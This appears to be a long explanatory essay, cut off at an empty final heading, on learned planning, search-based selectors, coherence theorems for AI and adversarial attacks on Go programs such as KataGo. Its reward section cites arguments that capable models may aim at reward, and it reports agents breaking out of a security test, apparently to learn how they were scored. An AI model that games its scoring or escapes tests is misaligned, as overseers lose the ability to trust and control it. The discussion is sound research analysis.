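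*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no built-in model of the game and no search code. Bush and colleagues found patterns of activity that represent, for each square, which way the agent will later move onto it and which way it will push a box off it.

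They then added these patterns to the network's activity in levels with a short route and a longer one. The agent usually followed the inserted plan and took the longer route. Its own plans grew over time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent dropped routes that didn't work. The plans also improved when the agent had extra time to compute before moving. This looks like a search that training produced, without any program code that compares options.

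Neither experiment identified a utility function inside a network. Both used small networks and games with fixed rules, where researchers know in advance which future moves to look for. Nobody has a comparable list of a chatbot's possible goals. For a developer, the main practical difference between built-in search and learned planning is that built-in search has separate parts to adjust. An engineer can change AlphaZero's search depth or its scoring network, but the Sokoban agent's planning and its evaluation of plans are spread through the same weights.

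### Search written out in text

When a reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 tries alternatives within one answer, no separate scorer determines which ones it drops. If this process optimised effectively for the wrong goal, we would expect longer reasoning to make its errors more systematic.

*The Hot Mess of AI* tested this by asking models the same question at least 30 times and dividing their error into two parts,

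error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. Suppose two models answer the same ten questions many times, and each is right 90 per cent of the time. The first answers every question correctly nine times in ten and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. The second is always right on nine questions and always gives the same wrong answer to the tenth. If we measure error by squared distance, both have the same total error, but the first has an error-incoherence of 0.9 and the second of zero.

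The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repair and questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions need more reasoning, the researchers also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer answers had much higher error-incoherence but were about as accurate.

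The effect of model size was less uniform. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more systematic on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were as random as smaller models' errors, or more so. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate an optimiser step by step. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

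*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this definition of incoherence differs from the ordinary meaning of the word, and that the paper switches between the two. A chatbot that always tried to please, but invented a different flattering falsehood each time, would have high error-incoherence despite pursuing one aim. The measure can also rise because a model improves. If a model gives the right answer to every question with probability p and one particular wrong answer otherwise, its error-incoherence under squared error is p. That could explain some of the increase with size on hard questions, but not the increase with length, where accuracy hardly changed. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues more broadly that a hypothesis unrelated to the models tested could also explain the results.

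The paper limits its conclusion to tasks where the training goal was roughly right. If developers train a model towards the wrong goal, the paper predicts that systematic errors will dominate as the model improves. Search against a faulty reward model produces errors of this kind, such as the flattering falsehood in the four-answer example.

Random errors are also easier to remove. When the researchers averaged the answer probabilities from several attempts by o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts and bias stayed the same. If half the error is initially variance, averaging 32 attempts leaves only about 3 per cent of the remaining error as variance. Averaging is seldom possible when an AI system acts in the world, because the system can't undo its first attempt before making the second.

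### Training a model to judge its own attempts

A developer can also combine reasoning in text with a selector. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), researchers from the Chinese company ByteDance and several universities trained one 36-billion-parameter model to write programs for coding competitions, judge whether the programs are correct and revise them. At run time, up to 16 threads work on a problem independently. In each round, the model writes or revises a program and judges it eight times. If all eight verdicts are positive, the thread stops. Otherwise the model reads one negative verdict and tries again, for up to 16 rounds.

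The system returns the program with the most positive verdicts. The judging is learned, but the rule for choosing among the candidates is fixed code. This is still explicit optimisation against a learned objective, with the same network supplying both the programs and the score. During training, a verifier rewarded the model for programs that passed a set of tests and for verdicts that agreed with the test results. The model had no access to the tests at run time.

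| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One answer | 34% |
| One thread, up to 16 rounds | 55% |
| 16 threads, up to 16 rounds each | 61% |
| 16 threads, with writing and judging trained separately | 60% |

These figures are for 456 hard problems, and the full system used 7.6 million tokens on each. Most of the improvement came from running the procedure. Training the whole procedure together added only about one percentage point over training the skills separately, and it made single answers worse (34 per cent, against 38).

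The model's judgement was the main bottleneck. In a test of an earlier version with eight threads and no revision, at least one program was correct for about 54 per cent of problems, but the system picked a correct one for only 48 per cent. With one verdict on each program instead of eight, it picked a correct one for 43 per cent. Zhang and colleagues infer that a better verifier would help more than further verdicts from the same one. Repeated verdicts from one network can share a mistake, which averaging does not remove, and the same limit applies to averaging a value network's estimates in a tree search.

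### Does training on reward make a network want reward?

Even if training produces planning inside a network, the plans need not aim at the reward the developers used. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people often confuse the reward with the network's goal. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. A cleaning robot rewarded for picking up litter may develop habits or goals concerned with litter, and it may never represent the reward. We therefore can't assume that a trained network tries to maximise its training objective.

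This argument concerns networks that run without a planner in their program code. It doesn't extend to systems like MuZero, whose code searches for actions with high predicted reward and value.

Ajeya Cotra gives a strong reason for doubt in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). Human judges make mistakes, so honest work sometimes doesn't earn the highest reward. In those cases, a network that understands how its developers train it will score higher if it aims for reward than if it aims to do the task well, and training will strengthen whatever raised the score. Turner's argument shows that training doesn't automatically produce a network that aims for reward, but it doesn't rule this out for a model capable enough to understand its own training.

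METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that broke out of a security test seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. This behaviour fits Cotra's concern, but an agent might also investigate the scoring to help it complete its task, without valuing the score itself.

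## Whether explicit search makes a system coherent

Researchers need experiments to find goals inside a trained network, but a built-in search compares its options in code that engineers can read. In the simplest case, this comparison is coherent without any training. Suppose a program has a fixed list of options, each with a fixed score, and always picks the highest. Its ranking is complete because any two scores can be compared, and transitive because the ordering of numbers is transitive. Deleting an option that the program didn't pick never changes its choice. If it accepts a swap only when the score rises, no series of swaps can return it to an option it gave up.

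Completeness and transitivity are two of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The other two, independence and continuity, concern gambles, so a full test must also check whether a system values an uncertain option at the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes.

### Which mechanisms maximise an expected utility

Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't determine how strongly one output is preferred to another or which gambles are equally good.

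The reward model may not average over outcomes either. Suppose one answer reliably saves a user ten minutes. Another saves eleven minutes 60 per cent of the time and wastes three hours the rest of the time. If each judge tries both and picks whichever went better, the second answer wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry model scores it 0.41 higher. The selector will return the second answer, although it wastes 65 minutes of the user's time on average.

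Tree search in the style of AlphaZero averages over outcomes, because the value estimate that minimises squared error is the average result (with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss). A perfectly trained network would assign each position a value equal to the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, so a certain draw would be worth the same as an even chance of winning or losing. This strength of preference comes from the engineers' choice of outcome values and loss function. If they had minimised absolute error instead, the best estimate would be the median result, and a 60 per cent chance of winning would be worth as much as a certain win. Even with squared error, the program only approximately maximises expected utility in play, because it plays the most-visited move, which does not always have the highest average value.

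Weighted ranking of posts maximises an expected utility by construction, but only for each post separately. X's program also lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. After that, the finished feed no longer follows a fixed utility for each post, though it might still maximise some function of whole feeds.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty fails the test for coherence. Suppose two answers have the same score s, and each has a base probability of one half. A policy that always gives the first answer has a KL divergence of ln 2 from the base policy, so its objective is s − β ln 2, where β is the weight on the penalty. A policy that tosses a coin between the answers is the same as the base policy, so its KL divergence is zero and its objective is s. The coin toss therefore has a strictly higher objective than always giving either answer.

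Raising the first answer's score by 0.1β makes the conflict with independence explicit. The objective now ranks always giving the first answer (s − 0.59β) above always giving the second (s − 0.69β). Independence requires this ranking to hold when each is mixed half and half with the same third option. If the third option is also the first answer, the first mixture always gives the first answer, and the second gives each answer half the time. The first mixture should therefore rank higher, but the objective gives it s − 0.59β and the second s + 0.05β.

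### Chance and choice

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, tries to reconcile this kind of objective with expected utility theory. The paper mainly studies an *entropy bonus*, which rewards a policy for spreading probability across actions. When the base policy gives all actions equal probability, a KL penalty and an entropy bonus differ only by a constant. Pitis distinguishes chance, where the environment determines the outcome, from choice, where the agent does. The independence axiom applies to chance, while other axioms apply to choice, including the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires the relative probability of two actions to stay the same when other actions are added or removed.

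Under these axioms an agent must choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's value, and must value the whole menu at

V = β ln Σ exp(Q/β)

which equals the average value of its choices plus β times their entropy. Suppose an agent has one action worth 1 and gains a second worth 0, with β = 1. It now picks the worse action 27 per cent of the time, and its average outcome falls from 1 to 0.73. With the entropy bonus, however, V rises from 1 to 1.31. Pitis interprets the bonus as the value of being able to choose instead of having an outcome imposed.

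The mathematics removes the contradiction, but it depends mostly on one further axiom, which says that an action's probability depends only on how much value the menu would lose without that action. Pitis calls this a strong assumption and accepts that the theory assumes the value of choice without explaining it. The value of choice is hard to apply to a finished chatbot, which draws answers from fixed probabilities and cannot reconsider, and the user in the example still gets 0.73.

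The independence of irrelevant alternatives also fails when options resemble each other. Pitis describes a language model with eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The formula gives the paraphrases about 91 per cent of the probability and the eleventh response about 9 per cent. Grouping similar responses first would correct this, but the choice would no longer follow the formula.

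### Random menus

Even a coherent selector can only choose from what it receives. With n = 4, best-of-n returns the ordinary answer 50 per cent of the time and the good answer 44 per cent, although it scores the good answer higher. It returns the ordinary answer only when none of the four samples is the good one. Someone who saw only the outputs would conclude that the system slightly prefers ordinary answers.

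Increasing n makes the system's behaviour match its scores more closely, which is useful only when the scores are right. At n = 13 it returns the good answer 76 per cent of the time and the ordinary one 12 per cent. By n = 256 it is even more consistent, because it nearly always returns the flattering falsehood.

### Knockout tournaments

Some systems replace the numerical score with a judge that compares answers in pairs. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In a knockout, two of the answers meet first and the winner meets the third. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. The same happens with the other two pairings, so the answer that sits out the first round always wins, and the result depends on which two answers are compared first.

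The system can also return a worse answer than one it has already rejected. Suppose there is a fourth answer, D, which is a copy of B with a typing error. The judge prefers B to D, but it prefers A to D and D to C, just as it prefers A to B and B to C. A program keeps a current favourite and compares each new answer with it, in the order B, A, C, D. A replaces B, C replaces A and D replaces C. The program returns D, although it started with B, which the judge prefers to D.

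Pairwise selection is currently used to choose between attempts at long software tasks. *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for this called Recursive Tournament Voting. An attempt can involve many commands and is too long to compare directly, so the model writes a short summary of each one. In the main experiments, it makes 16 attempts and compares the summaries in pairs, with eight votes on each pair, until one is left. Pairs worked better than groups of four, eight or sixteen. The full method also uses the best summaries to guide a second set of attempts. It raised Claude 4.5 Opus's score on SWE-bench Verified from 70.9 to 77.6 per cent, without access to the correct results when choosing.

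Extra votes improved the selection, as we would expect if they cancel random mistakes, but they don't cancel a cycle in the judge's preferences. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with a probability of two thirds on any one vote. With eight votes per comparison, and ties settled at random, each probability rises to 83 per cent. The result of a three-way knockout then depends more on which answer sits out the first round, because that answer's chance of winning rises from 56 to 71 per cent.

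Fitting ratings to all the comparisons together avoids a knockout's dependence on the draw. *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bradley-Terry model to combine pairwise judgements. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) tested Elo ratings, the system used in chess, against a knockout on mathematics problems. Elo was consistently but only slightly more accurate, and the knockout needed far fewer comparisons. For 16 answers, a knockout takes 15 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 120.

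A rating gives a transitive order for the answers on one menu, but a different menu can change that order. If the judge prefers A to B 60 per cent of the time, A ranks first when they are the only two answers. Suppose the menu also includes C, which loses to A 60 per cent of the time and to B 90 per cent of the time. B's average win rate is then 65 per cent and A's is 60 per cent, so B ranks first. Adding C, the worst answer, reverses the order of A and B, which can't happen when each answer has a fixed score.

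When preferences form a cycle, Nash learning from human feedback returns a mixture of answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that this mixture has almost the best possible worst-case guarantee of average welfare among rules that use only anonymous pairwise judgements of the Bradley-Terry kind. With a KL penalty, the guarantee still holds relative to policies that stay equally close to the base policy. A system that serves a divided group may therefore do well without ranking the answers.

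### Short horizons

A planner can maximise the same score at every step and still defeat its own plans. Suppose playing scores 1 point per step, while working once scores 2 points, then 0 for the next step, then 1.5 for every step after. The planner always looks two steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. Its best plan is always to play now and work at the last step it can see, so it keeps postponing work and never does it.

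| Plan | This step | Next step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play, then play | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Play, then work | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Work, then wait | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The best plan is to play now and work at the next step. At the next step the same table applies, so the planner puts off work again. It plays at all ten steps and earns 10. Working at the first step would have earned 2 + 0 + 8 × 1.5 = 14.

Each decision is coherent on its own, but successive decisions are inconsistent because the end of the plan keeps moving. Suppose that work also required a ticket, which costs 0.5 and is valid only for the following step. Buying a ticket and planning to use it is worth 1 − 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, which beats both playing twice and using a ticket already in hand. Even with nobody trying to trick it, the planner would buy a ticket at every step, let each one expire and earn 5 over ten steps.

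A longer horizon fixes this particular planner. Over H steps, working at once earns 1.5H − 1, while leaving work to the last step earns H + 1. These are equal at four steps, and from five steps onwards the planner works immediately. Another fix is to add an estimate of the value of the last simulated state, as AlphaZero and MuZero do with their value networks. The planner then doesn't have to simulate the later rewards one by one, but its consistency depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

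### Changing and disagreeing scorers

Developers retrain scorers, and successive versions can be inconsistent with each other even if each one is coherent. Suppose a coding agent's scorer ranks database B above database A, and the agent takes a day to move a company's records from A to B. After one update the scorer ranks C above B, and after another it ranks A above C. If the agent moves the records each time, they are back in A after three days' work, even though no single version had a cycle in its rankings. A change of weights can likewise reverse the order of two posts in a feed.

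Scorers can also rank the same drafts differently at the same moment. For example, one scorer might measure helpfulness and another safety, while a program accepts a new draft unless both score it lower than the current one.

| Draft | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 | 5 |
| Bold | 8 | 2 |
| Cautious, with an error | 4 | 4 |

The program will replace the cautious draft with the bold one, which gets a higher helpfulness score, and then replace the bold draft with the faulty one, which gets a higher safety score. Both scorers rate the faulty draft below the cautious one it started with. The program's preferences are incomplete because it has no ranking of the cautious and bold drafts. Adding the two scores would complete the ranking, but somebody would have to decide how much safety a point of helpfulness is worth.

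### The argument that capable AI will maximise utility

Many writers on AI safety have argued that advanced systems will outgrow failures of this kind. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* quotes the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's example of a person whose preferences among three cities form a cycle, and who therefore wastes money on taxi rides. Yudkowsky developed the case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), arguing that an agent whose choices don't fit any consistent set of utilities is following a *dominated strategy*, one that does worse by the agent's own standards than some alternative.

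The philosopher Adam Bales separates the argument into three premises. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, states them roughly as follows:

1. An agent that breaks any of the axioms is open to a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain.
2. An AI with roughly human breadth of ability, or more, won't be open to such trades.
3. Knowing that an AI acts as if it maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

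The first two imply that such an AI will act as if it maximises expected utility, whether or not it contains a utility function. The third makes this conclusion useful. Bales rejects all three as stated, but thinks weaker versions are defensible.

### Does every breach of the axioms lead to a certain loss?

Continuity is the clearest gap in the first premise. An agent might refuse to accept any risk of a particular disaster, however small, for the sake of a prize. It would pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent risk of the disaster, and would also pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. This may be unwise, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so it does not suffer a certain loss. Bales knows of no money pump that shows more than this.

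Defenders could reply that a capable AI would avoid such payments too, but Bales doubts it. An AI that cared about suffering in proportion to the number of sufferers might treat infinite suffering as infinitely bad, and so pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it. A swindler couldn't easily profit by promising the AI infinite rewards for £100, because it would consider whether the swindler was lying and whether it had a better use for the money. Bales prefers either to drop continuity, which workable mathematical models allow, or to keep it as an explicit simplifying assumption.

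Completeness is more contentious. Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, objects that no theorem shows that agents must either maximise expected utility or follow dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about dominated strategies, and Dutch book arguments constrain beliefs, not preferences. Theorems that connect dominated strategies with expected utility assume complete preferences.

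Thornley also proposes a rule that lets an agent have incomplete preferences without the losses. The agent never chooses an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. In the example with two scorers, the program may still swap the cautious draft for the bold one, but it must then refuse the faulty draft because it has already given up the cautious draft, which it prefers. The rule never forces the agent to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the choices ahead. The rule requires a memory of rejected options, which a simple selector lacks.

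Defenders reply that an English summary of a theorem needn't list every assumption, and that complete preferences are a natural one to make. Bales suspects that the money pump argument for completeness does succeed if it is only meant to predict how an AI will behave. An agent that follows Thornley's rule might look from the outside as if it had settled on a ranking as it went. The remaining disagreement is about whether training will produce complete preferences, and no money pump argument can establish that it will. Engineers impose completeness themselves when they build a search around a single score.

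### Will capable AI avoid such losses?

The argument for the second premise is that developers put great effort into making AI capable, discard weaker systems and increasingly use AI to improve AI. If being exploitable makes a system less capable, these efforts should remove that weakness.

Bales points out that successful institutions remain incoherent. Company boards operate under intense competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce the same cycle as three disagreeing scorers. Elected governments reverse their predecessors' policies, much as a retrained scorer can reverse an earlier version's judgments. Either the losses from incoherence are small or the benefits of these arrangements outweigh them. Similarly, knockout selection in software improves results even though it would mishandle a cycle.

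Coherence also gives only narrow protection against exploitation. A money pump costs an agent nothing until somebody knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and has the goods to trade. Someone with those advantages could often cheat a perfectly coherent agent by lying to it or by knowing more about the stock market. Developers might do more good by teaching the AI about finance than by removing cycles from its preferences.

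Full coherence also takes a lot of computation. Just 50 yes-or-no facts about the world give about a million billion possible states. An AI can reduce the work by grouping states, but it then loses detail that may matter.

Bales also describes a drawback of coherence for an AI that designs its successor. Suppose the designer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To give the successor transitive preferences, it must remove one of these, and it might replace the last with a preference for A over C. The successor will then spend resources to get A instead of C, which the designer considers a change for the worse. So an incoherent designer doesn't automatically have a reason to build a coherent successor.

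These points count against complete immunity, but an AI could still move towards it. Bales accepts that competitive pressure should push AI towards coherence, particularly in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. Yudkowsky's position is also more careful than the simple argument. In Bales's account, it is that an AI may be immune to the kinds of exploitation humans can carry out, and so look like a utility maximiser in most of its dealings with us.

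### Does the conclusion predict anything?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that any behaviour can maximise some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that for any history of behaviour we observe, some utility function ranks that history above every other. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that rewards those twitches. Coherence therefore doesn't imply that a system has goals in the ordinary sense, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off.

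Bales applies this to an apparent money pump, in which an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to get the apple back. The agent may value a banana most at the first swap, a carrot most at the second and an apple most at the third, in which case it has paid for what it wanted each time, just as a person who buys a return air ticket pays to end up where they started.

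AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* sets out Shah's objection as a numbered argument and then disputes its conclusion. The reply is most persuasive for a system that already has preferences about outcomes but sometimes works against its own aims, because removing those conflicts would make it pursue its aims more effectively. The reply does not apply to a system without such preferences.

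Another reply is to limit which utility functions count. The twitching robot's function is as long as the list of its twitches, whereas "win at chess" is short and lets us predict moves that nobody has yet seen. If capable systems tend to have simple utility functions, coherence helps us predict their behaviour. Bales agrees that some restriction would rescue the third premise. But we would need evidence about how AI systems turn out to justify the restriction, and that evidence may be more useful for prediction than the axioms are.

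### What built-in search adds

We don't need the argument from competitive pressure to show that a system with built-in search compares options by a score, because engineers designed it to. Shah's objection is also weaker here, because we can inspect the code and the scoring network instead of inventing a utility function to fit the behaviour. We know that AlphaZero's options are legal moves and that the outcomes it scores are wins, draws and losses. From this we can expect it to play strong chess, but we have no reason to expect it to resist being switched off, because that is not one of the outcomes it scores.

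Explicit search makes a system coherent only across the options that its scoring compares. In a chatbot with a best-of-n selector, the reward model scores one answer to one prompt, and its scores for different prompts have no common scale. The chatbot may tell a user who asks about speed to move from database A to B, another who asks about cost to move from B to C, and a third who asks about security to move from C to A. Each recommendation can be the highest-scoring answer to its prompt. If the users work for the same company and it follows all three recommendations in turn, it will pay for three moves and end up back on database A. To prevent this, developers would need to score the advice as a whole, with a record of earlier conversations and one consistent trade-off between speed, cost and security.

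## What an opponent can exploit in a system that searches

A system that ranks its options by one consistent score can still lose to an opponent who has found where the score is wrong. Researchers have studied this most closely in Go, because the rules determine the winner and the same network can run with any amount of search.

### Measuring exploitability

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the *value* of the game, v, is the best average result a player can guarantee against any opponent. A policy's exploitability is how far the best possible reply to it beats that value:

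exploitability(π) = average result of the best reply to π − v

Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1 and a loss −1, so the game's value is 0. A player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best reply is always paper, which earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. An opponent who tried only rock would break even, and one who tried only scissors would lose 0.25 a round, so neither would discover the weakness.

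Researchers have computed exact exploitability for a form of poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points, but Go has about 10¹⁷⁰, so they instead train an opponent and count how often it wins. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent may exist. If both programs play each colour equally often, the game's value is zero, and an opponent that wins a share w of the games proves an exploitability of at least 2w − 1. A win rate of 97.3 per cent therefore proves at least 0.946, where 1 is the maximum. A win rate below 50 per cent does not show that the program is exploitable, because a copy of the program would win half its games.

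A trained opponent's success gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a system is, and that bound can be very loose. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained an opponent that won roughly 20 per cent of games against AlphaZero running 800 simulations per move. They then trained in stages, raising AlphaZero's simulations per move from one to 800, and report a win rate of around 90 per cent. (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* gives the same result as 90 per cent against AlphaZero without search and 65 per cent at 800 simulations.) AlphaZero was no weaker than before, so the increase came from a better attack. In poker, the same team's opponent won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand from a reconstruction of the program Slumbot, while an older and simpler method had won 4,020 from the original.

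Timbers and colleagues also compared two versions of AlphaZero. The stronger version won 77 per cent of the games between them but lost about 40 per cent of games to an opponent trained against it, while the weaker version lost about 20 per cent. A program that is stronger in ordinary play may therefore be easier to exploit. But staged training changed the estimates so much that a better attack might reverse this ranking.

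### The attack on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by AlphaZero's method. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes attacks on the strongest version available in 2022. The paper estimates that this version plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with about 128 or more visits (simulations) per move.

The researchers trained the attacking program much as KataGo's developers had trained KataGo, but it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own turns. During its search, it also used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but gave the attacker no access to its weights. Because the attacker started with random weights, they matched it first with early versions of KataGo, then with later ones, and finally with KataGo using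 search.

The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing time used to train KataGo. It exploited a scoring rule in KataGo's ruleset that gives a player no points for an empty area that also borders the opponent's stones. The attacker secured one corner and left stones scattered over the rest of the board. KataGo treated those stones as dead and passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended with the attacker ahead. On average, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by 134.5 points, but it lost by 86.3.

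A little search defeats this attack. The attacker won 8 per cent of games when KataGo used 16 visits, and none with 32 or more. Two passes end the game, so even a short search reaches a finished position that can be scored exactly under the rules. The researchers also wrote a rule that stops KataGo from passing while the outcome is still open, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games played with that rule.

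They then trained a second attacker against KataGo with the passing rule, using about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's own training. This attacker found a different weakness, against which search gave much less protection. In the results below, the attacker used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
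| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games, so each could be wrong by ten percentage points or more. But KataGo still lost most of its games at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

### Why more search reduces the error without removing it

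The second attacker first builds a small group of stones that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join up into a ring. The attacker then slowly encircles the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game KataGo predicts a win with more than 99 per cent confidence, often until one move before the capture. In one game that an expert on the team analysed, someone who had played Go for a few months could have found the move that would have saved the ring.

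David Wu, who developed the Go program KataGo, suggested that such programs struggle to judge groups of stones that loop round and connect to themselves. These *cyclic groups* are very rare in normal play, so a program that learns by playing itself gets little practice with them.

To correct this mistake, the search has to look far enough ahead to reach the capture, because averaging over more positions doesn't correct it. If there are three plausible moves at each turn, looking six moves ahead means checking 729 sequences, and looking eight ahead means checking 6,561. An attacker that sets its trap two moves earlier would then make KataGo check nine times as many sequences.

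The researchers tested this on ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. They reran each position with more search and checked whether KataGo now ranked a winning move first.

| Visits | Positions solved, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

These positions came from an earlier version of the attacker, which trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits. The final version trained against up to 131,072 visits and set longer traps. KataGo's decisive mistake came on average 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 for the earlier version. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions that it had lost with a million, it chose a losing move in all five.

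### An attacker that amateurs can beat

The attacker is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its training therefore did not simply produce a better Go player. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. Elo ratings can mislead in such a case because they place all players in a single order of strength. The attacker's 97.3 per cent win rate against KataGo would put it about 620 points above a superhuman program.

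People can learn the attack too. The team's Go expert studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the same server. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose, and beat Leela Zero, another Go program, at 100,000 visits.

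The attacking program did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. The programs share the weakness, but exploiting it reliably requires either training against the particular program or a human who understands the general method.

### Three defences and the attacks that followed

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. The May 2023 version beat the original attacker in 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games without any search, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The researchers then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of games against that version at 4,096 visits.

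Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after more training, along with two others. For the second, they trained KataGo against the attacker, then the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. For the third, they tested whether the convolutional design of KataGo's network caused the error by building a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that processes the board differently.

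Researchers trained new attackers against each defended program. The table gives the attackers' win rates at three levels of search by the defender, leaving out any that the paper's summary of results does not list.

| Defended program | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% |
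| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last round | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | – | – | 78% |

All three defences worked much better against old attacks than new ones. KataGo's training on cyclic positions had cut the original attacker's win rate to zero. Tseng and colleagues report that training the attacker further brought its win rate back to 92 per cent, using 8 per cent of the computing time spent on the defence. A new attack, called the "gift" attack, led KataGo to give away two stones that it couldn't win back, because a rule against repeating earlier positions made the recapture illegal. KataGo made this mistake repeatedly, even though its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids.

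After nine rounds, the defended program beat every attacker from the earlier rounds but lost most of its games to the final attacker at 4,096 visits. The new versions of the ring looked much the same to people, who could defend against all of them equally easily. The defence also weakened the program's ordinary play. Its training had started from the 2022 version of KataGo, which won 66 per cent of games against it when both used 4,096 visits.

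The vision transformer lost 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, so convolutional networks can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself may learn to judge groups in a way that works in its own games but fails elsewhere. In theory, idealised versions of self-play lead to a policy that nobody can exploit, but real training runs lack that guarantee. Possible alternatives include training against a varied population of opponents, which takes more computation.

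The win rates don't show which defence was best, because each row involves a different attacker and gives only a lower bound on how often that system can be beaten. For example, the May 2024 version of KataGo lost more often than the December 2023 version, although it had trained on cyclic positions for longer. The team may have found a better attack.

Tseng and colleagues also propose measuring how much search protects a program by its *inference-compute robustness*, the rate at which its win rate against a given attacker rises as it gets more computing time. The baseline is how quickly the program improves against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. None of the defended programs came close to the baseline against its strongest attacker. However, extra search worked well against the gift attack and the separately trained cyclic attack, whose win rate fell from 81 to 4 per cent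 when the defender searched eight times as much. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a blog post about this research, suggests that the network may rate the key moves so low that the tree search hardly explores them without a huge number of visits.

*ResTNet* (2024), a later defence, alternates convolutional layers with transformer layers. It reportedly reduced the cyclic attack's average success rate significantly, from 70.44 per cent. The test used known cyclic positions, so it doesn't show how the network would do against an attacker trained specifically to beat it. Tseng and colleagues describe the network as more robust but still vulnerable.

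Finding new attacks takes most of the computing in such a defence. In the nine-round experiment, it took 18 times as much as training the defender. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that needs less computing, MADRID, which searches directly for situations in which an agent fails, without training an opponent. If such methods find a wide enough range of failures, developers could train on many more of them. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, since defending against each fixed attack takes little computing.

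### Language models and learned judges

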